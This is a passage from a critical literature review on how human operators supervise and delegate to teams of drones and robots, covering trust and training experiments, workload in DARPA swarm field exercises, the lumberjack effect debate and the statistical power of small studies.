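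People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable and keep trusting the others. If the same is true of plays, a trainee who has seen "follow" lose track of a truck will watch "follow" more closely but still assume that "patrol border" works. A trainer would then have to demonstrate the typical failures of every play, which takes longer with each play the designers add.

Showing operators only one kind of automation failure in training may even be harmful. In an experiment published in 2016, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on another simulated process. The automation was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others, and misdiagnosed them for the rest. A week later, all faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have concluded that missing faults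 was its only weakness. The risk is plausible but not established, because Bahner and colleagues saw no such harm. Their two groups accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often.

The differences in trust that the 2016 participants brought from training disappeared during the test. This fits what Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation*, that a failure affects trust and checking more than a run of correct advice does. Once everyone has seen the automation fail, its reliability in training matters less.

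*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches more pessimistic conclusions: experts become complacent too, simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The first two are compatible with the training experiments, because people who practise with an aid that always works see no failures to learn from. The third is too strong if it means that training has no effect, but most of Bahner and colleagues' students still followed the wrong diagnosis after hours of training and an explicit warning.

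It is also uncertain how far trust in one vehicle affects trust in the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones in the same group, so one unreliable drone may not ruin their trust in the others. Only a comparison with inexperienced people could show whether this ability came from experience.

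Operators can also trust automation too little. Chen and colleagues' 2010 review describes an experiment in which 84% of participants tended to neglect a target-detection aid even though they knew it was better than they were. Some people misjudge whether they or the aid is more accurate, while others judge correctly but still prefer to stay in control. Combining performance feedback with practice scenarios reduced both errors. Training that only demonstrates the automation's failures could make operators who prefer to stay in control even more reluctant to call a play.

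### Telling operators how far to trust the software

In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tried to influence operators' trust in an automated planner with a short text. Forty-eight people used the MIT simulator from the replanning experiments to supervise four vehicles in two 20-minute missions. After a slide tutorial and a 15-minute practice session, a third read favourable comments about the planner from previous users, a third read unfavourable ones, and the rest read nothing. For example, one user had found the system intuitive, while another had not always understood the planner's decisions (*In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine*, The Psychologist, 2015).

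Some distrust was appropriate, because the planner's schedules were good but not the best possible. In a test run, an operator who accepted every schedule and never intervened covered 56% of the search area. The participants averaged 63%, and the best of them reached 85%. But intervening could also reduce coverage, since participants covered less than 56% in 16 of the 96 missions.

Favourable comments raised trust by about 14% compared with no comments, while unfavourable ones did not lower it significantly. By the end of the experiment, trust no longer differed significantly between the groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much of the area they covered, although the researchers had predicted 69% for people who read unfavourable comments and 60% for those who read favourable ones.

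The researchers emphasise that, among people who played video games at least weekly, those who had read unfavourable comments performed 10% better than those who had read favourable ones. The explanation given is that gamers tended to trust the planner too much and the unfavourable comments corrected this. But only 18 gamers took part, of whom five had read unfavourable comments and six favourable ones. With groups this small and no overall effect in the experiment, the result needs repeating before anyone trains operators this way.

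Unfavourable comments may also have led to serious errors. In 14 missions, operators destroyed a friendly target or one that their orders did not yet allow them to attack. Eleven of these were among the 32 missions by people who had read unfavourable comments, or 34%, compared with 5% for everyone else. This group also responded more slowly to two of the five timed messages. Distrust of the planner may have distracted them from their orders. The numbers are small, but a commander would probably not accept more of these errors in exchange for searching an area 10% better.

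As another form of encouragement, the experiment showed each participant a chart comparing their progress with that of earlier users, who had done well in one version and badly in the other. Participants compared with the better users did not cover significantly more of the area than the others. They were 30% less confident in their performance, and 79% of them wrote of pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the others.

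### Gaming, spatial ability and attentional control

The gamers in the 2015 experiment differed from other participants in more than trust. People who played more often were busy for less of the mission, spent less time on each new schedule, and kept track of targets for more of the time. But how often they played had practically no correlation with how much area they covered in the search.

In the RoboLeader pursuit, gaming seemed to help when participants had to steer the robots themselves, with 70% of frequent gamers surrounding the truck compared with 43% of the others. Chen and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the percentages match 14 people out of 20 and three out of seven, and a standard test of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.36. Frequent gamers also answered more questions about the mission correctly, which is better evidence of an advantage. Chen and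 colleagues cite an Air Force study with similar results, in which gamers sometimes performed as well as experienced pilots.

These findings don't show that playing games makes people better drone operators, because people who are quick at such tasks may be more likely to take up gaming. They also don't show that automation removes the gamers' advantage, because most participants surrounded the truck with RoboLeader's help, which left little room for a difference between gamers and non-gamers.

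Chen and colleagues also tested spatial ability by having people compare rotated cubes and work out directions. They measured attentional control with a questionnaire on how well people can focus and shift their attention. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people with higher spatial ability found more targets, and people with better attentional control reported lower workload. In the pursuit task, neither trait affected success at surrounding the truck or finding insurgents. Chen and colleagues suspect that spatial ability would have mattered more if the truck had been faster. These results are too inconsistent to be a strong basis for selecting operators.

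Attentional control may be more useful for deciding what to teach each person. Chen and Terrence tested imperfect alarms in an experiment described in the 2010 review by Chen and colleagues. False alarms harmed people with high attentional control more, because they stopped using the alarms, whereas missed events harmed people with low attentional control more, because they relied on the alarms too much. At the depot, the first group might need practice in acting on an alarm after several false ones, and the second in looking west when no alarm has sounded.

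### What weeks of practice might change

Practice could make choosing a command much faster. If a month's practice cut the choosing time in the earlier break-even example from one second to a fifth of a second, it would be worth considering an alternative when the play failed as little as 2% of the time, rather than 8%.

However, operators can also become faster because they call the same play out of habit instead of choosing one. Someone who always calls "patrol border" hardly pauses, and would look like an expert in a log of switch times. To tell habit from skill, researchers would have to include an event that the favourite play handles badly. Comparing switch costs and success between each player's early and late trials in the 2006 RoboFlag experiment would be a modest first test.

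Practice may also change which form of control people prefer. The 2010 review cites research by Lee and Moray in which people tended to work by hand when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and to use the automation when their trust was greater. Training that only improves steering could therefore make operators delegate less, even where the plays are better.

The opposite worry is that operators who call plays all day will forget how to steer. Bainbridge (1983) argued that when a person has to take over an automated process, something has probably gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. This is a strong reason to maintain manual skills, but Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and did not measure how fast skills decay.

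In one fault-diagnosis experiment summarised in the 2010 review, people who had used the most highly automated aid did worse when they returned to manual work. The researchers recommended medium levels of automation where operators need to keep their manual skills. By contrast, in the 2010 drone experiment on misfit events, people with the highest-level plays responded fastest when they could revert to manual control, possibly because clicking a waypoint is easy to remember, while diagnosing a fault takes knowledge that people have to keep using. If so, drone operators are more likely to lose their judgement about where to send a drone than their ability to enter waypoints.

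None of these experiments lasted long enough to settle the matter:

| Experiment | Vehicles? | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, pursuit | yes | about 1 hour | about 1.5 hours |
| Clare, Cummings and Repenning | yes | slides and 15 minutes' practice | two 20-minute missions |
| Bahner and colleagues | no | a 4-hour session, then 1 hour with the aid | 100 minutes |
| 2016 process-control experiment | no | 3.5 hours | 3 hours, a week later |

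The longest known gap between training and test in the table is one week, in the 2016 experiment, which measured how people dealt with faulty automation, not whether they could still steer. To measure how manual skill decays, researchers would have to give operators the same kind of misfit event at the start of their service and again several months later, and compare those who had only called plays with those who had steered by hand for an hour each week. A flexible interface would make weekly practice easy because the manual controls are always available. But people tend to choose the easier of two tasks, so operators might not practise unless somebody scheduled it.

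## Field exercises and expert evaluations

In DARPA's field exercises, one of the swarms had two commanders who had worked on the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours in an average week. They had to cope with problems that simulators usually leave out, such as flat batteries, high winds and lost radio contact.

Field exercises rarely have a control condition, in which the same people run the same mission with a different interface. Weather, faults and targets change from day to day, and repeating a run is expensive. An exercise can therefore show that an arrangement works, but not that it works better than another.

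### Calling tactics for a swarm

DARPA's OFFSET program (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) held six exercises at US Army training sites that resemble towns. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes how one team controlled its swarm. The commander wears a virtual-reality headset, looks at a model of the town with the vehicles in it, and gives orders with two handheld controllers. Most orders are "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building or exploring its interior. Walker and colleagues, who include Playbook's Christopher Miller, call tactics a narrower version of plays.

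Before each mission, the team prepares a plan that groups tactics into phases. The commander can then use one signal to start a superplay, which sends many vehicles to different jobs. The commander can also call a single tactic and name the vehicles, name a group, or let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. At the lowest level, the commander can send one robot to one point. In Furukawa's grid, an interface with this range of options is fully flexible.

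Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They measured the two commanders' workload at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarm of small drones and ground robots had to search the mock town for clues to a target's location and then secure the target. Printed tags represented clues, civilians and enemies, and some enemy tags could put a vehicle out of action until a "medic" revived it.

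The figure of 100 robots needs qualification. On the eight outdoor shifts with workload data, the team had between 27 and 140 real vehicles, usually with simulated ones as well, but the shift with 140 had two commanders. On 16 November, a single commander had 91 real vehicles, 81 of them drones, and deployed 74 in the first 35 minutes. The commander reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. That total counts the different vehicles used over time, not the number moving at once. Simulated vehicles take the same orders as real ones, but they never get in one another's way.

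Even so, 74 real vehicles is about nine times as many as in the largest RoboFlag team. One person may have been able to manage that many partly because most of them could fly. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, workload rose with the number of ground robots, but that drones often meet fewer physical barriers. One person might not manage a swarm of this size made up mainly of ground robots.

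### Estimating workload from heartbeat and speech

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks used 30-second stretches of these signals to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload, and the software produced an overall estimate every five seconds. The headset could not be combined with the team's eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload with an average value from an earlier model. They then calculated

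workload = 100 × (measured components + filled-in components) ÷ 70.4,

where 70.4 is the highest total in the earlier model. They classed 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

This method can follow changes during a shift without interrupting the commander, but its data had large gaps. The visual part of the estimate never changed, even though a person following dozens of vehicles in a headset relies heavily on sight. The noise meter kept failing. Even on the five shifts with usable data, only 22% of its readings were good, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values from a similar distribution. The neural networks came from laboratory work in which one person supervised one simulated aircraft.

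Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached the overload threshold. That is 3.1%, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. No estimate was low enough to count as underload. These are the results for six of the twelve shifts:

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles | Estimates in overload | Average estimate | Average self-rating |
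|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 51.9 | 22.1 |
| 14th, 08:00 | about 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% | 43.1 | 37.2 |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, later 30 simulated too | 7.7% | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| 17th, 12:00 | real and simulated, with many restarts | 6.1% | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% | 48.4 | 28.7 |
| 18th, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) | 42.2 | 37.5 |

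The number of vehicles explains little of the overload. The overload share was largest on a rainy day, when a commander ran 26 simulated vehicles from a hotel conference room. It was 0.5% and 7.7% on the two shifts with about 90 real vehicles, though with different people in command.

The estimates also don't match the ratings the commanders gave about every ten minutes. The hotel shift had the lowest average rating of the twelve shifts and the highest average estimate. Across all the shifts, the two averages are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. Part of the mismatch may be because the two commanders used the rating scale differently. But Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress and fatigue seem to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, which depend on heart rate and breathing. The true share of overload could therefore be lower than 3.1%, though it could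 be higher if the commanders were often visually overloaded.

### What made the work hard

On 16 November, a large group of official visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and 70 of the shift's 127 overload estimates fell in that period. Commanders normally wait while the vehicles launch and find their way around one another, but with visitors watching, the commander gave extra orders early to get blocked vehicles moving. Some of the overload therefore came from the commander's choice to intervene. Walker and colleagues cite research on "neglect benevolence", in which a swarm does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, because it has to settle again after each new order.

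The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on the 17th, while the communications network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the shift, drones of one type began falling from the sky, probably because of the wind, while the commander was receiving no position data. The commander could not start ordering the remaining drones of that type to return until several minutes later.

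Walker and colleagues found that in the exercises, failures of individual vehicles could add a lot of stress and take up the operator's attention, even though researchers often say that a swarm can tolerate the loss of individual members. A simulation in which every vehicle carries out its commands will underestimate the work these failures create.

Adams and colleagues give examples of orders to groups and to single vehicles, but do not count how many there were of each. On the 16th, the mission plan opened with eight tactics, each for several vehicles. Later, the commander sent out drones in groups of seven, gave orders to one to four ground robots at a time, and prepared one tactic for almost sixty vehicles. According to Walker and colleagues, operators often dealt with large groups of drones early in a mission and with individual robots later.

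Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one increased their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". They did it when they could not rely on the software to choose. For example, the software assigned drones to tactics without distinguishing real ones from simulated ones, so one commander once had to pick out only the simulated drones in the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

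This was a kind of misfit event that RoboFlag players did not face. A player with four robots could take over one and let the others continue, but the swarm commander had to assemble a whole group by hand. Adding a "simulated vehicles only" condition to the tactic, as Miller suggests doing with conditions for plays, would probably have avoided most of this work.

The study could not measure how much work the tactics saved, because nobody commanded the same swarm without them. Adams and colleagues, who belonged to the team that built the system, write that the commanders completed their missions, but they report no mission scores to compare with the workload estimates. The study is good evidence that a highly trained person can run a large swarm with this kind of interface, but it cannot show whether choosing freely among levels of control is better than using a fixed level.

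### How many people one commander needs

Other team members set out the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the computer that passed on the orders. One of them decided which tactics the commander should issue. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, because they had to turn their attention away from the swarm and back again.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work among five roles. Its swarm commander follows the situation but does not control the vehicles. A swarm operator turns the mission plan into tactics, and can keep working on tactics by asking a "swarm health engineer" to command individual vehicles or investigate faults. The paper claims a ratio of more than 150 real and simulated vehicles per operator, but the ratio per person is lower because the swarm takes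 several people to run.

Adding a second commander reduced the perceived workload for only one of the two. On the afternoon of 18 November, they divided their part of the town between them. The commander monitored by sensors had no overload and felt that the workload had fallen. The other, who was not monitored, felt that it had risen because of the extra talking and the need to work out whose orders had caused what.

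### Comparisons with newer interfaces

User studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some of the comparisons that the OFFSET exercises lack, though on a much smaller scale. *HORUS* (2025) compared giving goals to a team of mobile robots through a mixed-reality interface with steering the robots directly. People finished about 23% faster with the goal-based interface, but their overall workload was almost the same (2.43 versus 2.48 on a five-point scale).

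The total scores were similar, but parts of the questionnaire differed. Average mental demand was higher with goals than with steering (3.1 compared with 2.5), and average frustration was lower (1.6 compared with 2.5). People who gave goals tended to send the robots to different areas, while those who steered often dealt with one robot at a time. The extra mental demand may have come from planning for the whole team. However, ratings varied so much between people that the differences in both mental demand and frustration could be due to chance.

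In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a swarm either directly or through a helper robot that herded it. Their workload averaged 9.66 with the helper and 11.87 without it on a 21-point scale, a significant difference. Workload did not differ significantly between swarms that kept close together and those that tended to scatter.

An operator with a manageable workload may still not understand what is happening. *FleetScape* (2026) used SAGAT to test pilots who supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones. As the fleet grew, their average score for perceiving the state of the mission rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but their score for understanding it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Commanders of large swarms might show the same pattern, and sensors that record heartbeat and speech would not detect it.

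### What naval experts thought of mixed delegation

Experts can judge an interface before anyone builds the vehicles. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) asked naval experts about ways to delegate to a fleet of uncrewed boats. The researchers first designed two interfaces, each with one level of delegation throughout. With "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the operator selects one, but if the operator does not choose in time, the software goes ahead with its own proposal. With "goal delegation", the operator sets goals and the software chooses and starts the tasks, so the operator can intervene only after they have started.

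Two experts tried both levels in a scenario that became increasingly urgent. Each had strengths, but neither was clearly preferable in every situation. Van Tuijn and colleagues then designed a mixed version in which the software collects and interprets information largely by itself, but the operator keeps more control over decisions. Routine manoeuvres start automatically, while actions that could endanger people or escalate a conflict need approval. Two other experts evaluated this version, and van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that mixed levels suit real operations best.

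The conclusion is plausible, and it resembles the earlier advice to automate information gathering heavily and keep people involved in risky decisions. But it rests on the opinions of four people, and the two who evaluated the mixed version were not the two who had compared the uniform ones. The researchers also did not build an interface for "play delegation", which lies between the two levels tested on their scale, so the experts gave no opinion on plays.

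The study reports preferences but no data on workload, speed or errors, and van Tuijn and colleagues say that they have not yet fully evaluated the claimed benefits. They list confusion about who is in control as a possible drawback. The Air Force routing experiments give some reason to take this seriously, since participants did worse when related tasks had different levels of automation.

In the researchers' example of the mixed design, a "human-approved" action can also go ahead when a visible countdown runs out. An operator busy with another boat would then approve a dangerous action by doing nothing, the same risk as with management by exception in the MIT bombing missions. The countdown should be tested before anyone uses it.

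In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots use plays to control four drones in a NASA simulation of wildfire monitoring. This appears to be the simulation with the software assistant described earlier. The pilots seemed to prefer having the assistant, but it made no significant difference to their performance, workload or situation awareness. Their preference is not evidence that the assistant helped, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

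### Planning drone missions from a fighter cockpit

Fighter pilots would have even less time to manage drones, because they also have to fly an aircraft. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich worked with several fighter pilots to design a display for this job (*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, 2026). Planning software assigns tasks to all the drones, and the pilot supervises the plan, changes it or chooses between alternatives. In their example, eight drones are about to attack an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The software then shows the pilot two new plans side by side.

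The display shows each plan at three levels of detail. The top level shows the expected chance of success, the second shows the risk and how well the plan meets the mission's objectives, and the third has icons for factors such as timing and danger to the drones. Icons turn yellow or red when something is wrong, and the pilot can open further details. The pilot can therefore choose how much to inspect, much as Playbook lets an operator choose how much to specify.

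The second level matters because a single percentage can hide the trade-off the pilot has to judge, such as between a plan more likely to destroy the target and one more likely to bring the drones back. If the display showed only the overall chance of success, the pilot would be accepting the value the software assigns to a drone.

The pilots' involvement shows that the design reflects their needs, but not that they can use it well in flight. Ernst and colleagues plan to evaluate it with fighter pilots next. In earlier simulation studies of the same display style, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal system states accurately. Choosing between two attack plans is harder, and a useful test would include a recommended plan that looks good at the top level but has a serious fault two levels down.

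## What reviews and meta-analyses add, and how strong the studies are

The lumberjack effect is the idea that the more a system automates, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Researchers named it after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. For example, a fighter pilot who accepts the software's plans without opening the details will do well while the plans are sound and badly when one has a hidden fault. This matters for delegation because an operator who calls a superplay hands over much more than one who sets a waypoint.

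### More automation across 18 experiments

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the software had more authority over a step, or if it took over a later step in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the depot, software that decides to follow a moving truck and sends the drones has a higher degree of automation than software that only highlights the truck.

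Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and treated two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages:

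| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Reported one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a secondary task while it worked | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Only the first result is strong. The tests were one-sided, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would double the p-values, to about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for situation awareness. The workload result is weaker still. Its p-value seems to be a mistake, because the researchers give a t statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments, which corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.11. Two of the 12 experiments found that workload rose with more automation, and four found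 no relationship.

The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that the harm is greatest once the software starts choosing actions instead of only analysing information. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that boundary, and the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. However, the table of individual results shows that only two of the six measured it, with values of −0.82 and −1. The same Berlin researchers ran both, and two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The −0.90 is therefore much weaker evidence than an average over six experiments would be. Keeping people involved in choosing actions is still sensible advice, and the experiment by Rovira and others on battlefield decisions supports it.

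The results for drones do not fit the general pattern. At least two of the 18 experiments involved supervising several drones or planning their routes, and neither found that more automation improved routine performance. One, by Calhoun and others in 2009, was the only one of the 16 experiments in which routine performance got worse as automation increased. The other, Cummings and Mitchell's bombing simulation, was coded as zero. It had three people in each group and could hardly detect an effect, but it counted as much as a large experiment that had found no difference. The researchers acknowledge that this coarse coding may have hidden real trends.

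### The dispute over control rooms

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either unaided or with a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. Crews with more automation did not cope worse when a valve failed to close, and their situation awareness appeared to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

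Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). Their best objection is that the failure was in a plant valve, while the software that helped the crews kept working. At the depot, the equivalent would be a truck breaking through the fence, which good automation should help with. The lumberjack effect concerns only failures of the automation itself, such as the "follow" play losing the truck.

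They also object that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further removed from the work as automation increased, as the lumberjack model predicts.

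Finally, the experiment had only eight crews. With eight pairs of results, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or larger, so this one could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. Low power cannot explain why awareness seemed to improve, though the choice of measure might.

The objection about the valve shows that the experiment did not refute the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued in 2018 that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over at all. A later commentary on the dispute recommends Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour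 the absence of an effect. This would be an improvement only if the assisting software fails during the next experiment.

### Why fixed degrees do not settle the case for choice

Even a perfect test of the lumberjack effect would not answer the main question about delegation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats how much control software has, when it has it, and the granularity of that control as separate design choices. The lumberjack comparisons address the first, and they show what happens to people who are assigned a degree of automation, which may differ from what happens to people who can change it.

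By the earlier break-even rule, letting operators change the degree of automation is worthwhile only if they foresee enough of the failures to make up for the effort of choosing. But the experiments on failure mostly involve unexpected breakdowns, which give operators no reason to switch beforehand. Free choice should help more when operators can recognise in advance that the automation does not suit the situation, as with a play that was never meant for people on foot. It might also help with surprises if operators have stayed in practice or are watching more closely, but the evidence for this is limited.

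Experiments with fixed degrees also leave out the extra workload from switching between degrees. A series of three experiments with 40 people each found that workload stays raised for a while after a task passes between manual and automatic control. An operator who switches often could face this extra workload many times in one mission.

### Reviews of automation that changes during the work

Reviews of changeable automation are more relevant to the question, although they mostly cover adaptive automation. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the US nuclear regulator in *Adaptive Automation* and found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. It also helped them recognise its failures and recover, though there was less research on this. But they define adaptive automation by its triggers, such as poor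 performance or high workload, so their conclusions have little bearing on operators who decide for themselves how much to delegate.

The 2025 meta-analysis *Teaming with Technology* includes both kinds. Its subject is industrial work, but its evidence also includes experiments on supervising several drones. It combines 35 studies and expresses the benefits as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations:

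| Outcome | Benefit (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures cannot show whether operators should be able to change the automation themselves, because the analysis pools changes made by the system with changes made by the operator and gives no separate estimate for either. The comparison groups had either fixed automation or none, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

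The figures themselves may also be unreliable. The paper does not list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, although it describes a method for measuring this variation. The three confidence intervals have exactly the same width, which is unlikely when a different set of studies measured each outcome. The estimates should be given little weight until someone can check the data.

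*Teaming with Technology* does cite experiments that compared adaptable and adaptive automation directly. In work by Sauer and others, people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident with adaptable automation than with adaptive automation. However, one of these experiments found no clear difference in performance on the main task when stress was low. Participants in the study by Kidwell and others were also more confident when they set the level themselves.

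Gloria Calhoun, whose Air Force laboratory produced much of the drone research on changeable automation, favors letting operators choose the level of automation. In *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Calhoun (2022) calls this approach the forefront of human-automation teaming. She and others had earlier built an interface that let pilots switch between four modes, from manual control to high-level plays. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016) reports promising results for one person supervising several aircraft, and says participants wanted even more flexibility, to combine modes within a single task. Such requests show that people like having options, but they are weak evidence that people use them well, since operators in several of the drone experiments hardly used the aids they had.

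Automation does not necessarily lower workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies have found about the same workload in partially automated driving as in manual driving.

### What an experiment with twelve people can detect

No meta-analysis has pooled only the delegation experiments, so their conclusions depend on how well each experiment could detect a difference. Many tested only 12 to 18 people. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference when there really is one, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

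Suppose 12 people each use two interfaces. The researcher calculates the difference between the two scores for each person, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This gives the standardised difference, *d*. The test statistic is

*t* = *d* × √12 ≈ 3.46 × *d*.

With 12 people, *t* has to exceed 2.20 to be significant at the 5% level, so the observed *d* must be at least 0.64. Chance will push the observed value below the true one about half the time, so the true *d* has to be about 0.9 for an 80% chance of a significant result. By the usual convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An experiment of this size can therefore reliably detect only differences above 0.8, and has about a 35% chance of detecting a medium one.

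Suppose each person rates the workload of two interfaces on a 100-point scale, and the differences between their two ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. Twelve people are then enough to detect a true difference of about 13 points. If the observed difference is 3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6.5 to 12.5. The researchers would report no significant difference, but one interface could still be 12 points more demanding than the other, so they would not know which is better or whether the difference matters.

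This affects some of the best-known results, including the claim that flexibility stopped helping RoboFlag players when they had eight robots. Testing it means comparing the advantage of flexibility with four robots to the advantage with eight, and each estimate has its own random error. If the errors are independent and equally large, detecting a change in the advantage takes about twice as many people as detecting an advantage of the same size. The evidence that the advantage disappeared with eight robots is therefore weaker than the evidence that it existed with four.

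Small experiments could easily have missed decision overhead too. Tatasciore and colleagues tested 73 students in their first experiment on choosing how much information a decision aid provides. The students rated their workload higher when they could choose, even though that block had only half as many missions as the one without a choice. The reported statistics imply a standardised difference of about 0.29. An experiment with 12 people would have had about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and nearly 100 people would have been needed for an 80% chance.

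Unusually for this literature, Tatasciore and colleagues calculated their sample size beforehand. Based on their earlier studies, they needed 73 people for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43. The calculation was for comparing two fixed amounts of information, not for comparing choice with no choice. Even so, their finding that choice did not improve accuracy is more informative than a similar finding from a dozen people would be.

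Small experiments can also overestimate the effects they find. If the true difference is 0.43 and only observed differences above 0.64 are significant, every significant result in the right direction exaggerates the benefit by nearly half or more. The early RoboFlag results may therefore overestimate how much flexibility helps, even if it does help.

Some results are credible despite a small sample. Players in the 2006 RoboFlag experiment each completed 75 trials, which reduces the random error in each person's average, and their pauses were more than twice as long when they changed strategy. A difference that large can be detected with few people, although extra trials per person do not show how much operators differ from one another. The slight rise in workload among players who had both plays and waypoints is less certain.

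### Many comparisons and a narrow range of people

The eight interfaces in the RoboFlag experiment form 28 pairs at each of two team sizes, or 56 comparisons in all. If the interfaces were all equally good and the researchers tested every pair at the 5% level, they could expect about three significant differences by chance for each outcome they measured. They may have run far fewer tests or corrected for the number of tests, but a reader cannot tell from the abstract. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming, before they collect data, the one or two comparisons that matter.

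Another limitation is that most participants were students or other young volunteers who had just learned the task. The MUSIM experiment recruited only young men who often played video games. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the lumberjack effect, but only three of its 18 experiments used experts, so it was unlikely to detect a change. Professionals might use a flexible interface better because they know when a plan is going wrong, or worse because they have settled habits. RoboFlag's opponents were scripted, which further limits the range of situations tested.

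Self-rated workload can be biased because operators always know which interface they are using, whereas patients in a drug trial need not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. If participants can guess which interface the researchers designed, they may rate it more favorably, and a larger sample would not correct this. Comparing two interfaces that look equally new would reduce the bias, as would measuring workload with a secondary task, which does not rely on participants' opinions.

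### Who ran the experiments and who has repeated them

Christopher Miller of Playbook and Raja Parasuraman, the main proponents of delegation, co-wrote the 2005 RoboFlag paper and worked on the 2010 experiment on misfit events. Miller also co-wrote the description of the swarm interface used in DARPA's field exercises.

This does not make the results wrong. The same researchers reported that flexibility lost its advantage with eight robots, and Parasuraman later called the evidence preliminary, which is not how people behave when they only want to promote a product. But developers can influence a result without intending to. They choose the missions and write the plays, and they may build their own interface with more care than the one they compare it with. Independent repetition is the best protection against this, and there has been little of it:

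| Finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| RoboFlag players did best with both plays and waypoints (2005) | Fern and colleagues compared plays plus manual control with manual control alone, but not with plays alone |
| Flexible interfaces lost their advantage with eight robots (2005) | No direct repetition; Fern and colleagues saw no such loss when they went from three drones to five, but the number of events stayed the same |
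| Players took longer to change strategy than to repeat an order (2006) | Squire and Parasuraman found the same in 2010, in the same kind of game |
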